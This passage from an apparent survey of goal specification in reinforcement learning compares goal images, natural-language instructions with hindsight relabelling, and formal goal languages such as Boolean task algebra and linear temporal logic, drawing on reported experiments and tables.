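He and Myers make the most practical objection, which is that a user would probably have to do the task first to get a photograph of it finished. This is less of a problem for someone who wants the same result repeatedly, such as a table laid the same way every evening, because one photograph is enough. The problem doesn't arise for the rover, which can choose goals from its own observations. In other cases, the usual reply is to train on images and let users give instructions in words, as He and Myers do.

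A photograph of the goal also specifies details that don't matter to the task, which weakens the argument that distance to an exact target gives a graded signal. Vélez García and colleagues tracked a learned distance estimate while a robot successfully moved a cube to its target. The estimate stayed near its maximum throughout, even as the cube arrived, because the arm's position and other nuisance variables still didn't match the goal.

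One reply is to define the goal using only the parts of the state that matter. OGBench has a variant whose goals contain only what the success check uses. Vélez García and colleagues let the user mark the relevant numbers after training, so the same network can be given a cube position, a cube orientation or a gripper position as its goal, though it still had difficulty with the cube's full pose. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) describes states as sets of facts. The agents that learned to solve large planning problems were those that relabelled their attempts with some of these facts instead of full states. All these replies work, but using them means accepting that the goal is a region, and someone has to know which parts of the state belong in it.

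The agent can instead learn a compact representation of the goal that leaves out the rest. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) shows in *OGBench* experiments that success depends on how the agent learns this representation. A representation that is good enough for estimating values can omit details the agent needs to choose its next movement, and such representations failed entirely on the four-cube task. Representations learned together with the policy did better, especially with camera images. But the agent doesn't learn what the user cares about from either kind of training. If the recordings show the arm moving a coffee cup, the cup's position affects which actions reach the photographed state, so the representation may keep it even if the user doesn't care where the cup is.

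Worlds that are new each time, such as those in Craftax, are the hardest case. Projection helps only if the relevant parts recur, and the coordinates of a tree or a furnace change with each new world. A goal such as "stand next to a tree" needs a test that works wherever the tree is. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues accept this limit and exclude abstract goals from their method unless someone can translate them into observable states or into rules that a program can check.

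## The case for instructions as goal regions

An instruction such as "stand next to a tree" can serve as a goal in every new world, as long as someone can check whether it has been satisfied. Jiang and colleagues' learning method relies on this condition, and so does their claim that language strictly generalises goal states.

### Two functions instead of a target

Their agent works in a simulated scene with five coloured balls. At each step it picks a ball and pushes it in one of eight directions, so it has 40 possible actions. The instructions are questions, such as "There is a green sphere; are there any rubber cyan balls behind it?", and the agent has to make the answer yes.

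The method needs two functions. Ω(s) lists sentences that describe the state s, and is used when the agent fails, to describe what it did instead. Ψ(s, g), the goal predicate, supplies the reward by testing whether the sentence g is true of s. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a person or an image-captioning model could serve as Ω, and a person or a question-answering model as Ψ. In their experiments, a program served as both. It had the exact positions of the balls and tested each sentence in a list.

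The program also defined what the words meant. Ball B counts as behind ball A if it lies within a set distance of A and a set angle of straight back. A ball at the far end of the table doesn't count, although many speakers would say it is behind A. Different distance and angle limits would give the same sentence a different goal region.

### Hindsight instruction relabelling

Suppose the agent has to put the red ball left of the blue block, but after three pushes the ball is in front of the block. The agent has failed, but its last push made another sentence true, "the red ball is in front of the blue block". *Hindsight instruction relabelling* uses that sentence as the goal.

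Before each push, the program lists the sentences that are false of the scene. After the push, it tests them again and keeps those that have become true. The agent stores the push in its memory with the original instruction and the reward it earned, then stores it again with each kept sentence as the instruction and a reward of 1.

Earlier pushes helped bring this about, so they get some credit too. For each push, the algorithm randomly picks four later moments when some sentence became true, and stores the push with a sentence from each. The reward is γᵏ, where k is the number of steps between the push and the later moment. Jiang and colleagues set γ to 0.9.

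| Push | Reward for "ball left of block" | Sentences that became true | Reward for "ball in front of block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | none | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | "ball in front of block", "block behind ball" | 1 |

Andrychowicz and colleagues relied on Q-learning to pass value back to the early steps, whereas Jiang and colleagues assign a discounted reward to those steps directly. Jiang's group admits that this reward usually isn't the correct value, but the agent still learned enough from it. Without any relabelling, the agent did much worse.

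The method also worked from camera images, though training took longer. In this version, the agent chose from 800 actions, each combining a starting point on a 10 by 10 grid with a direction. To help it learn, Jiang and colleagues added a bonus of 0.25 for moving any object and used just the name of the moved object as the instruction in some relabelled examples. They report that the agent can learn without the bonus, but their conclusion that the method needs no hand-made reward shaping fits the version with exact positions better than the one with images.

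### What the wording contributes

If only the region matters, an instruction could just as well be a number, with 17 standing for "cyan ball behind green ball". Jiang and colleagues tested this and other replacements for sentences, using the same relabelling. They counted how many instructions an agent carried out in a 100-step episode. The agent received a new instruction whenever it succeeded or had spent ten steps trying.

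When the agent received a single number in place of each of the 600 instructions, it did as well as with sentences, or better. Jiang and colleagues then gave each instruction up to 20 numbers, 12,000 in all, to imitate having many ways to say the same thing. Performance fell sharply, because the agent had to learn each number separately. With sentences, performance improved as paraphrases took the total past 10,000, since paraphrases share words. This is a real advantage, but the need to handle many phrasings comes from using language, and a designer who could manage with 600 numbers would have lost nothing in this test by using them instead.

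Another agent received only a count of the words in each instruction (a "bag of words"). It learned faster at first but levelled off at about eight instructions per episode. The plateau makes sense because word counts can't distinguish "ball left of block" from "block left of ball".

In the last alternative, a network compressed each sentence into a list of numbers from which it could restore the sentence perfectly. The list did not represent the words separately, and the agent did poorly with it. The table gives the average number of instructions the agent carried out per episode, including for sentences it had never received in training.

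| Encoding and test | Training sentences | Held-out sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences, random 30% held out | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Sentences, "red" never in the first half in training | 20.1 | 8.1 |
| Lossless code, random 30% held out | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Lossless code, "red" never in the first half in training | 7.5 | 0.8 |

An agent that acted at random managed about 0.2. With sentences, the trained agent carried out an instruction roughly every five steps, and it did just as well on a random selection of new sentences. The result on new sentences is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the 600 instructions probably ask for the same arrangement, and most of the held-out sentences would then have had an equivalent in training. Five balls and four directions allow 80 statements of the form "A is behind B", but each has a mirror image, such as "B is in front of A", so they describe only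 40 different regions.

The test with "red" is harder because the word appeared only in the second half of sentences in training, whereas the test sentences began with a red ball. The agent still carried out about 45 times as many instructions as a random agent, while the agent with the lossless code lost 90 per cent of its performance. Mirror images matter here too, because "There is a red ball; is the blue ball behind it?" describes the same arrangement as "There is a blue ball; is the red ball in front of it?", which was allowed in training. The agent could probably already produce most of the arrangements in the test, so the fall from 20.1 to 8.1 looks like a failure to understand familiar words in a new place rather than a failure of control.

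### Sentences as actions

Jiang and colleagues then added a second policy above the first. The upper policy, π_h(g | s), selects a sentence based on the current scene. The lower policy carries it out for five steps, and then the upper policy selects another based on the new scene. Sentences are the upper policy's actions, so ordinary Q-learning can train it. It selects from a fixed list of 80 sentences, or 240 in scenes with cubes and cylinders as well as balls.

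The designers train the lower policy first and can reuse it for any task that its sentences cover. They used one lower policy for three tasks with the five balls. In the first, the balls had to satisfy ten constraints, only six of them distinct because some were equivalent, such as "red left of green" and "green right of red". In the second, the agent had to line the balls up by colour, and in the third it had to arrange four of them around the fifth. The upper policy received a reward of −10 at every step until all the conditions held.

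With rewards this rare, exploration is the main difficulty. Random pushes almost never solved the tasks, but random sentences did much better because each sentence the lower policy carries out leaves two balls in a definite relation.

Jiang and colleagues compared their two-level agent, which uses sentences, with three others. A single-level agent using Q-learning solved two of the three tasks. Option-Critic, which must invent its own subtasks, and HIRO, whose upper level gives the lower one a target state, both learned nothing useful. HIRO's target state in these tasks was the coordinates of all five balls. The two-level agent with sentences again solved all three tasks when it worked from camera images, while the single-level agent solved none. In the scenes with mixed shapes, the upper policy couldn't learn from images, so it received exact positions, and training had not finished when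 the researchers reported the results.

HIRO is the most interesting of these competing methods because it uses exact targets where Jiang and colleagues use regions. But its failure is only weak evidence against exact targets. Jiang and colleagues suspect that it failed because the reward was rare, and their own lower-level policy had already been trained at length using a program that identified which sentences were true.

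Regions can be poor waypoints because the agent may enter one at a state from which it can't reach the next goal. The two-level agent partly avoids this problem by choosing each instruction after seeing where the balls are, instead of planning a route in advance. This helps as long as every mistake can be undone, which is usually the case when the only actions are pushes.

### Does language strictly generalise goal states?

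As predicates, goal regions strictly generalise single goal states, because an exact target is a region with one member. On the 5 by 5 grid, "the ball is in row 2, column 3, and the block is in row 4, column 1" is true of one state out of 600.

An agent receives sentences from a vocabulary rather than arbitrary predicates, and in these experiments the vocabulary covers objects and four directions. If someone moves every object on the table one cell to the right, the photograph changes, but every sentence about which objects are left of, right of, in front of or behind others stays as true or false as before. So no sentence of this kind, or combination of them, can single out one arrangement.

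Two objects on the grid can have eight such relations. Four are diagonal, such as "left and in front", and each is true of 100 states. The other four are straight, such as "left and in the same row", and each is true of 50. An instruction built from direction words can't be more specific than that, so it can't specify an exact state. A photograph can specify any of the 600 exact states but can't express "left of", which an instruction can, so with a limited vocabulary neither kind of goal generalises the other.

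Ten more words, for five rows and five columns, would let instructions specify any cell on the grid. The agent would then have to learn to follow instructions that use these words, which Jiang and colleagues didn't test. Their tasks didn't require exact positions, because the balls could be anywhere on the table as long as they were in the right order. Exact positions would matter to someone who wanted a table laid the same way every evening.

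### Who supplies the descriptions

When Jiang and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one of the three reviewers objected that the environment has to report whether each sentence is true, and called this "a very strong assumption". Jiang and colleagues conceded in their reply that games such as Montezuma's Revenge, a standard test of exploration, have no such labels. The same reviewer thought that most of the improvement came from relabelling, and that the comparison was unfair because the rival agents couldn't use this information.

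That objection is hard to answer for the sorting tasks. The results show that it helps to know which sentences are true, but not that sentences are better than target states for directing one policy with another. The objection doesn't affect the test with "red", because both encodings had the same supervision there. Another reviewer questioned that test, asking why a lossless code should count as non-compositional and why the agent didn't read it with the same kind of network as the sentences. In the published version, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the code may still be compositional to some degree.

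Two reviewers also complained that the upper policy picks from a fixed list and so makes no use of the structure of language. Jiang and colleagues tried an upper policy that generates its own sentences. It did about as well as one with a fixed list, but its sentences tended to have too little variety.

The paper lists two limitations: the descriptions came from a supervisor with access to the true ones, and the instructions were specific to one small world. The second limitation was normal at the time, as Luketina and colleagues found that most studies of language in reinforcement learning generated sentences from a simple grammar and a small vocabulary.

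Röder and colleagues tried to do without the supervisor's descriptions. When their simulated robot arm succeeded, the instruction it was following correctly described what it had done. They trained a network on these successes to turn a sequence of states into an instruction. When the arm touched the wrong object, the network generated the instruction used for relabelling. The network replaced Ω, but a program still had to decide when the arm had succeeded.

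Their results complicate the case for relabelling. In the hardest setting, with nine colours and three shapes, the arm succeeded about 40 per cent of the time without relabelling, about 30 per cent with correct descriptions from a program, and about 65 per cent with descriptions from the network, which got many words wrong. Röder and colleagues suggest that the errors added useful variety. They also point out that an arm may interpret an instruction correctly and still move badly. If it aims for the green cube and bumps into the blue one, relabelling trains it to use the same clumsy movement to reach the blue cube. With five training runs per method, these explanations remain guesses, but correct descriptions evidently don't guarantee better learning.

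### Agents that set their own goals in words

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, did the opposite. They kept a source of true descriptions and had the agent learn the success check. The agent gets no instructions or rewards. It moves around a flat world with three objects at a time, such as a cactus, a dog or a sofa. It can grasp the objects, make animals grow by bringing them food or water, and make plants grow by bringing them water.

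At the end of each episode, a program acting as a parent describes what the agent has achieved, for example "grasp red cat". The agent adds the sentence to its list of known goals and stores it with the final state as a positive example. Known sentences that the program didn't mention become negative examples for that state. From these pairs the agent learns a function that takes a state and a sentence and predicts whether the sentence is true. It then uses this function to compute its rewards. The negative examples are reliable only because the program mentions every goal in its vocabulary that the agent achieved.

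A companion paper, *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020), explains the design of the learned function. The function is applied to each object separately, and the scene satisfies the instruction if any object passes. A network turns the sentence into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which are multiplied by the object's features. For "grasp any red thing", the numbers can keep the colour and suppress the type. The lists of ones and zeros in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* serve a similar purpose, but the user chooses them, whereas this agent learns its lists from descriptions.

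A function that sees one object at a time can't check whether one object is to the left of another, so Karch and colleagues gave it pairs of objects (six in a scene with four objects). It could then recognise goals such as grasping an object that started to the right of a dog. On goals of this kind that were absent from training, it scored 0.97, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

Colas and colleagues' agent also invents its own goals. If it has learned "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", which differ by one word, it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. It can then turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree" and practise that goal, using its learned success function to check whether it has succeeded. Only about 45 per cent of the goals it invented were achievable. "Grow red lamp", for example, was impossible.

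Inventing goals raised the success rate on goals that the program never described from 51 to 76 per cent. For example, the descriptions had taught the agent to grow animals, but nobody had told it that plants could grow. When researchers first asked it to grow a plant, it brought food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. But its success function counted the goal as met only when the plant got water. Once the agent began setting itself this goal, it learned to bring water more often.

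The improvement depended on several conditions. Random strings of words didn't help, and neither did a version that invented a larger share of impossible goals. A policy that processed the whole scene instead of each object separately gained nothing from invented goals. The program also placed the objects needed for the chosen goal in the scene. The agent only recombines words it has heard, so it can only find new regions that those words can describe.

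Impossible goals waste practice, and they become more of a problem as the list of goals grows. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studies a small language model that learns by reinforcement in a text-only world. The model chooses from 25,000 goals, each pairing an instruction with a starting scene. Eighty per cent are impossible, often because the scene lacks a necessary object, and only about 25 goals involve the hardest task, growing a carnivore.

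The agent estimates its chance of success at each goal, now and at an earlier point in training, and practises goals in proportion to the difference. The estimate stays near 0 for an impossible goal and near 1 for a mastered one, so both get little practice. A goal whose estimate has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a lot. The estimates come from a language model, so success at one goal also changes the estimates for goals with similar wording. The agent reached at least 90 per cent success on all four types of task. An agent that tracked each goal separately did not reach that level, and one that used groups of goals drawn up by experts learned faster than both. The agent selects from goals given in advance and doesn't invent its own. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes a language-model agent that proposes its own task, in words, when the user gives it none.

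### Instructions as goals in 2025 and 2026

Pretrained models can now write the descriptions that Jiang and colleagues needed a program to produce. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language model a text version of an agent's attempt and asks which instruction the agent was following. *AgentHER* (2026) applies this idea to failed attempts by language-model agents, and keeps a new goal only if two other models agree that the attempt achieved it.

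Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, use it to train vision-language-action models. They start with an algorithm called GRPO, which has the robot try the same instruction several times (eight in their simulations) and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If all eight fail, none is better than average and the robot learns nothing.

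The method gives a vision-language model the video of one failed attempt and a list of the objects in the scene. The model either writes an instruction that fits what the robot did or reports that nothing meaningful happened. If it writes an instruction, it then scores all eight attempts against it, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for unclear cases. All eight need the same instruction because GRPO compares them with one another.

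In simulation, this reached the final performance of ordinary GRPO with about a fifth of the attempts. A real robot arm was at first unable to put a green container in a bowl. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ordinary GRPO. In a simulated task of closing a microwave door, Xu and colleagues shuffled the new instructions among the groups but left the videos and rewards unchanged. Success fell from 94 per cent to zero, so the gain came from matching the instructions to the right behaviour.

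Relabelling may have worked better here than in the hardest setting of Röder and colleagues because of the kind of mistake the robot made. The real arm was good at grasping but often picked up a roll of tape whatever the instruction was, and a correct description of what it did addresses that fault. Xu and colleagues note that the method helps little when a robot keeps failing in the same uninformative way.

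Relabelling also complicates training with GRPO, which is designed for actions that the policy chose for the instruction it is learning. The policy chose the relabelled actions for a different instruction. The exact correction multiplies together one probability ratio for each step so far, and over a long attempt the product typically shrinks to about 10⁻¹². Xu and colleagues instead correct each step separately, which introduces a small bias.

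Two-level agents whose levels communicate in sentences are now common in robotics. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists Hi Robot, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 among the systems that plan in language. If a user asks for a sandwich, the upper model in Hi Robot may send the lower one an instruction to open the bread bag. These upper models are pretrained vision-language models that generate their own sentences, so the reviewers' complaint about a fixed list no longer applies.

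*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the upper level contributes. The study tested the same lower policy with the user's request given to it directly, with a simple upper level above it, and with a carefully designed one. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
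| Carefully designed upper level | 78% | 67% | 81% |
| Simple upper level | 70% | 41% | 66% |
| No upper level | 70% | 25% | 51% |

The best version in simulation had information a real robot would lack, such as which objects were touching. A version without this information placed 12 of 15 pieces of fruit correctly on a real robot, compared with 9 for the simple design and 3 with no upper level. The upper model's size made little difference, but the lower policy had to respond to changes in wording. When Hu and colleagues trained a lower policy further on a single instruction, the whole system's success rate fell from 73 to 32 per cent.

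Sentences, code and goal images can each connect the two levels. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes sentences as flexible but sometimes ambiguous, code as precise but brittle, and goal images as rich but resource-intensive to generate. According to this review, designers currently prefer sentences because they suit the vision-language models these systems are built on.

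## The case for formal goal languages, and how goals combine

Some researchers avoid giving agents goals in ordinary language, mainly because it is ambiguous. "Pick up something blue and a box" can mean a single blue box, or two objects one after the other. A policy that learned from labelled examples will probably follow whichever reading was more common in them. Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, prefer instructions in a formal language, especially where safety is at stake, because a formula has a well-defined meaning.

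Formulas also combine by fixed rules, so an agent that has learned to satisfy the parts of a formula may be able to satisfy the whole by combining what it has learned in the same way. Under some conditions, the resulting behaviour is provably optimal.

### Or, and, not

The *Boolean Task Algebra* of Nangue Tasse and colleagues does this for the words "or", "and" and "not". It applies to tasks that share the same states, actions and physics. Every action has exactly one outcome, every attempt ends in one of a fixed set of goal states, and the tasks differ only in the reward for ending there. In the strict version this final reward has only two values, a high one for desired goals and a low one for all others. If r_A and r_B are the final rewards of tasks A and B, the combined tasks have these rewards:

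| Task | Final reward at each goal |
|---|---|
| A or B | max(r_A, r_B) |
| A and B | min(r_A, r_B) |
| not A | (r_high + r_low) − r_A |

The four-room maze has a goal in the centre of each room. Suppose reaching a desired goal gives a reward of 2 and reaching any other goal gives −0.1. The desired goals are the two upper rooms for the task "top" and the two left rooms for the task "left". For the top right room, "top" gives 2 and "left" gives −0.1, so "top and left" gives the minimum, −0.1. Only the top left room still gives 2. The formula for "not" turns 2 into −0.1 and −0.1 into 2, so "not top" rewards reaching the two lower rooms.

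Some earlier methods approximated "and" by averaging the two rewards. The top right room would then give 0.95, almost half the full reward, although it isn't on the left.

### Why ordinary value functions can't be combined

The combined reward is easy to compute, but an agent trained on it would have to learn the new task from scratch. Nangue Tasse and colleagues wanted to combine the learned values directly, but this doesn't work with ordinary value functions because they cover only the nearest desired goal.

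Suppose the agent is in the bottom right room, 2 steps from that room's goal, 6 from the top right goal, 8 from the bottom left goal and 14 from the top left goal. Each step costs 0.1. The value of "top" is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, using the top right goal, and the value of "left" is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, using the bottom left goal. The correct value of "top and left" is 2 − 1.4 = 0.6. No formula can compute this value from the values of "top" and "left" alone, because if a new wall lengthened the route to the top left goal to 20 steps, the correct value would fall to 0 while the other two stayed the same.

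Extended value functions avoid this problem by keeping a separate entry for each goal. While the agent learns about one goal, it receives a penalty for stopping at a different one. The penalty must be large enough that stopping at a nearby wrong goal is never worthwhile. Nangue Tasse and colleagues multiply the difference between the highest and lowest rewards by the greatest distance between any two states. In a maze where the highest and lowest rewards differ by 2.1 and the greatest distance is 20 steps, the penalty is at least 2.1 × 20 = 42.

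The agent can then apply the three operations to the learned values, one goal at a time. For "or" it takes the maximum and for "and" the minimum. For "not", it computes

Q_not A = (Q_all + Q_none) − Q_A

where Q_all belongs to the task in which every goal is desired and Q_none to the task in which none is. The table gives the values for the agent in the bottom right room.

| Task | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Highest |
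|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Left | 0.6 | −0.7 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Top or left | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| Top and left | 0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Not top | −1.5 | −0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Top or left, but not both | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 1.4 |

The agent heads for the goal with the highest value in the row. For "top and left", that goal is the top left room, although two other goals that the base tasks reward are closer. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that these combined values equal those the agent would have learned by training on the combined task.

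Two base tasks are enough for all 16 sets of rooms, because the answers to "is it at the top?" and "is it on the left?" identify each room. The number of base tasks therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of goals. In a version of the maze with 40 goals, the agent needed 7 base tasks, whereas an earlier method that could only handle "or" needed 40. Each extended value function takes only a constant factor more experience to learn than an ordinary one.

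The method also worked in a simple video game, where the agent sees an image and collects objects of two shapes and three colours. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could, without further training, collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

### A task as a set of goals

Each goal's column in the table contains only two different numbers. The top left room is worth 0.6 when it is a desired goal and −1.5 when it isn't, whatever the rest of the task is. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that this always holds if actions have predictable outcomes and there are only two final rewards. The rewards along the route to a goal add up to the same total in every task, so only the final reward can differ.

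A task is then nothing more than its set of desired goals. "Or", "and" and "not" become the union, intersection and complement of sets, and the agent needs only Q_all and Q_none. For each goal in the set it looks up the value in Q_all, and for every other goal it looks up the value in Q_none. The original method learned these two functions and a further log₂ of the number of goals, rounded up. With 16 goals, that makes 6 functions instead of 2. (In the four-room example even one would do, because the two numbers in each column always differ by 2.1.)

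In a maze with 16 rooms, both methods found the best policies with enough training, but the version with two functions found them sooner. In the video game, the original method needed less training for each function but more in total. There was no sign in either experiment that the extra base tasks improved the final behaviour.

This result supports exact target states as much as it supports formulas. The agent learns only to reach single goals, and the logic selects which of them count. But somebody has to list the states in the region, which is easy for four rooms and impossible for "the ball is left of the block" on a real table, because infinitely many states qualify. A set also can't express a preference, such as the top left room if possible and otherwise the top right one, although the original proof does cover tasks with more than two final rewards.

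### When actions have random outcomes

As with the push onto the ridge between two trays, single-goal values can be insufficient when chance decides the outcome. The counterexample that Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof construct has one action for every non-empty set of goals. The action for a set with k members costs 0.5/k² and takes the agent to one of those members at random. A desired goal is worth 1 and any other goal 0. With two goals, the average returns are:

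| Action | Cost | If only g₁ is desired | If only g₂ is desired | If both are desired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to g₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to g₂ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Go to either at random | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

Each of the three goal sets has a different best action. The same is true with more goals, so an agent that chooses among a small number of stored policies can't always act optimally.

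Ordinary mazes are much less extreme. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof retrained both methods in mazes where the agent sometimes slips and moves in one of the three directions it didn't choose. At low slip rates, both methods earned almost as much as the best possible policy. When half of all moves slipped, both fell short, the original method by more. In the maze with 16 goals, where reaching a goal is worth 2, they compared the methods on tasks where about half the terms contained a "not". The version with two functions earned 0.02 more than the original when a fifth of moves slipped and 0.85 more when half did.

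The likely reason is that "not" combines three learned functions, each with its own errors, whereas looking up values in a table adds no new errors. The gap grew with the share of negated terms, which supports this explanation. In the video game, where only one of the five tasks used a "not", slipping affected both methods equally. The mazes were also a fairly easy test of the theory, because the action that ends an attempt never slipped.

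### What a set of end states can't express

Suppose a robot arm moves the ball to the left of the block twice, and the table ends up looking the same both times, but the arm touches a hot plate on the way only on the first attempt. A goal predicate tests only the final state, so it must give both attempts the same result. It can't require the arm to avoid the plate, press one button before another, or keep moving back and forth between two places.

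*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Pnueli introduced in 1977, can express all of these. It starts from *atomic propositions*, yes-or-no statements about a single state, such as "the robot is in a green zone". Each one is a goal predicate. A *labelling function* gives the propositions that are true in each state, and LTL adds symbols to specify when propositions must be true. In the table, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

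| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F a | a is true at some point |
| G ¬b | b is never true |
| ¬b U a | a is true at some point, and b is never true before then |
| F (a ∧ F b) | a is true at some point, and b is true then or later |
| F (a ∧ X F b) | a is true at some point, and b is true at a later step |
| G F a | a becomes true again and again, without end |

Let "blue" mean that the robot is holding something blue, and "box" that it is holding a box. F (blue ∧ box) means that the robot eventually holds a blue box. F (blue ∧ X F box) means that it eventually holds something blue and, at a later step, a box, but a robot that picks up one blue box and holds it for two steps also satisfies this formula. A user who wants two different objects has to rule that out. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of picking up a blue object that isn't a box and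 then a box that isn't blue, which is written F (blue ∧ ¬box ∧ X F (box ∧ ¬blue)). Each formula has a fixed meaning, but a user can easily write one that means something slightly different from what they intended.

### From a formula to an automaton

To follow an LTL formula, an agent needs to know what has happened so far. A program can work out what the agent has to remember by translating the formula into an *automaton*, a set of memory states with rules for moving between them.

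Qiu, Mao and Zhu (2023), in *Instructing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Agents with Temporal Logic Objectives*, give the example of a robot on a walled floor with coloured zones. It has to reach a white zone without entering a black one first, and then a red zone without entering a yellow one:

¬black U (white ∧ (¬yellow U red))

If the zones don't overlap, the automaton works like this:

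| Memory state | White | Black | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: still needs white | go to 2 | failed | stay in 1 | stay in 1 |
| 2: still needs red | stay in 2 | stay in 2 | failed | done |

A yellow zone is harmless in memory state 1 and fatal in memory state 2, so the robot's position alone isn't enough for a policy to determine whether to avoid it. If the policy also receives the memory state, the task is again to reach a goal region, made up of all situations where the memory state is "done". A set of end states can therefore express order and avoidance if the state includes the right memory.

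Endless tasks, such as alternating between yellow and white zones forever, have no "done" state. A *Büchi automaton* represents such a task by requiring the agent to keep returning to a particular memory state. No finite attempt can show that the agent has succeeded, so researchers count how many rounds it completes in a fixed time.

The agents in *Skill Machines* combine automata with the Boolean Task Algebra. In one task, a simulated robot has to go to a button and then to a cylinder without ever entering a blue region. A separately learned skill for reaching the button doesn't work here because it will cross a blue region on the way. During training, the agent therefore also records whether it has entered or left a blue region since it set out. This splits "reach the button" into two goals, one where the agent has not entered or left a blue region on the way and one where it has, and the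 agent can use the algebra to select the first.

Given a new formula, a program builds the automaton and plans a route through it. For each memory state on this route, it combines the learned skills with "or", "and" and "not". With three propositions, there are 256 conditions the agent might have to bring about and 256 it might have to maintain, so learning a separate skill for each combination would be impractical. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues prove that the agent will complete the task if actions have predictable outcomes and the necessary goals are reachable. It may not take the shortest route, because it plans each stage without considering where it will have to start the next.

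Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested this approach in a small grid that represents an office. The agent had to run errands such as delivering both coffee and mail, in either order, without breaking any decorations. Its success rate rose to about 100 per cent, and two learned functions again did as well as 13.

### Agents that follow unseen formulas

Qiu and colleagues train a robot only to reach single zones. A second network learns how easily the robot gets from each zone to every other zone. Given a formula, a search finds the route through the formula's automaton that the robot is most likely to complete, and the robot then reaches the zones on that route one by one. The robot never trains on formulas, so a new formula does not have to resemble any seen in training.

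But an agent that pursues one zone at a time can overlook how entering that zone affects the others. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026), which has the same title as the 2025 paper, tests this. All green zones disappear as soon as the robot enters a purple zone, so a robot that has to visit both colours must go to green first. A method that pursues one subgoal at a time succeeded in 51 per cent of attempts, about the same as picking the order at random. The paper's own agent succeeded in 95 per cent.

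Their agent follows a new formula in these steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton and searches for sequences of steps that lead to success.
2. It writes each step as a pair of short conditions, one to make true and one to avoid. If a step is possible when a is true alone, with b, with d, or with both, but never with c, the condition becomes "a and not c".
3. A learned value function estimates how likely the agent is to complete each sequence from its current position, and the agent chooses the most promising one.
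4. The policy receives the whole sequence as its goal, with less weight on later steps, and acts until the memory state changes. Then steps 2 and 3 start again from the new memory state.

In training, the agent practises random sequences of at most two steps. It gets +1 for completing a sequence and −1 if it makes a forbidden condition true. It doesn't need to see a complete LTL formula until the test.

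The table compares it with two earlier methods. DeepLTL also receives a whole sequence, but as lists of permitted combinations instead of short conditions. GenZ-LTL pursues one subgoal at a time. In the last three tests, the robot moves crates and vases around a warehouse, and GenZ-LTL had to run without a hand-designed simplification of what the robot sees.

| Test | New agent | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
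|---|---|---|---|
| Visit purple and green | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Visit purple or red, then green | 95% | 77% | 49% |
| Deliver a crate to region B without putting it down on the way | 95% | 67% | 6% |
| Be in region A with a crate and a vase | 97% | 78% | 77% |
| Carry a crate and a vase to the door and put both down there | 77% | 12% | 45% |

For the last two tests, Jackermeier and colleagues trained all the agents on at most two conditions at a time and then asked for three, so the combinations were new to them. The new agent succeeded in 77 to 97 per cent of attempts on six such tasks. It also did better than the others on sequences of up to 12 steps. The way the agent reads the conditions evidently matters. The 2025 version used a general-purpose network for formulas, but a network of that type learned quickly at first in the warehouse and then became unstable. The final version adds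 up the parts of each condition in a fixed order, first everything joined by "and" and then everything joined by "or".

These agents have clear limits. *Jaxolotl* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) reimplemented six methods to compare them under the same conditions. The methods that can look ahead struggled as the number of propositions grew. The methods that coped better were short-sighted and relied on assumptions specific to the environment. In the worst case, the automaton's size is also doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though building the automaton took less than half a second for the 12-step tasks.

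The tasks are also physically simple. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) has 19 environments for testing agents that follow LTL, including some with a robot arm. The arm only has to reach or avoid coloured regions, because Guo and colleagues deliberately left out grasping.

More fundamentally, all these agents are given a correct labelling function. In the experiments, a program reports whether the robot is in region A or holding a crate, just as one reported to Jiang and colleagues' agent which sentences were true. Jackermeier and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope to learn the labels or obtain them from pretrained models. Relying on given labels also limits how much ambiguity a formula can remove. LTL defines "and", "then" and "until", but F left remains ambiguous until someone decides which distances and angles count as "left".

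### Translating English into formulas

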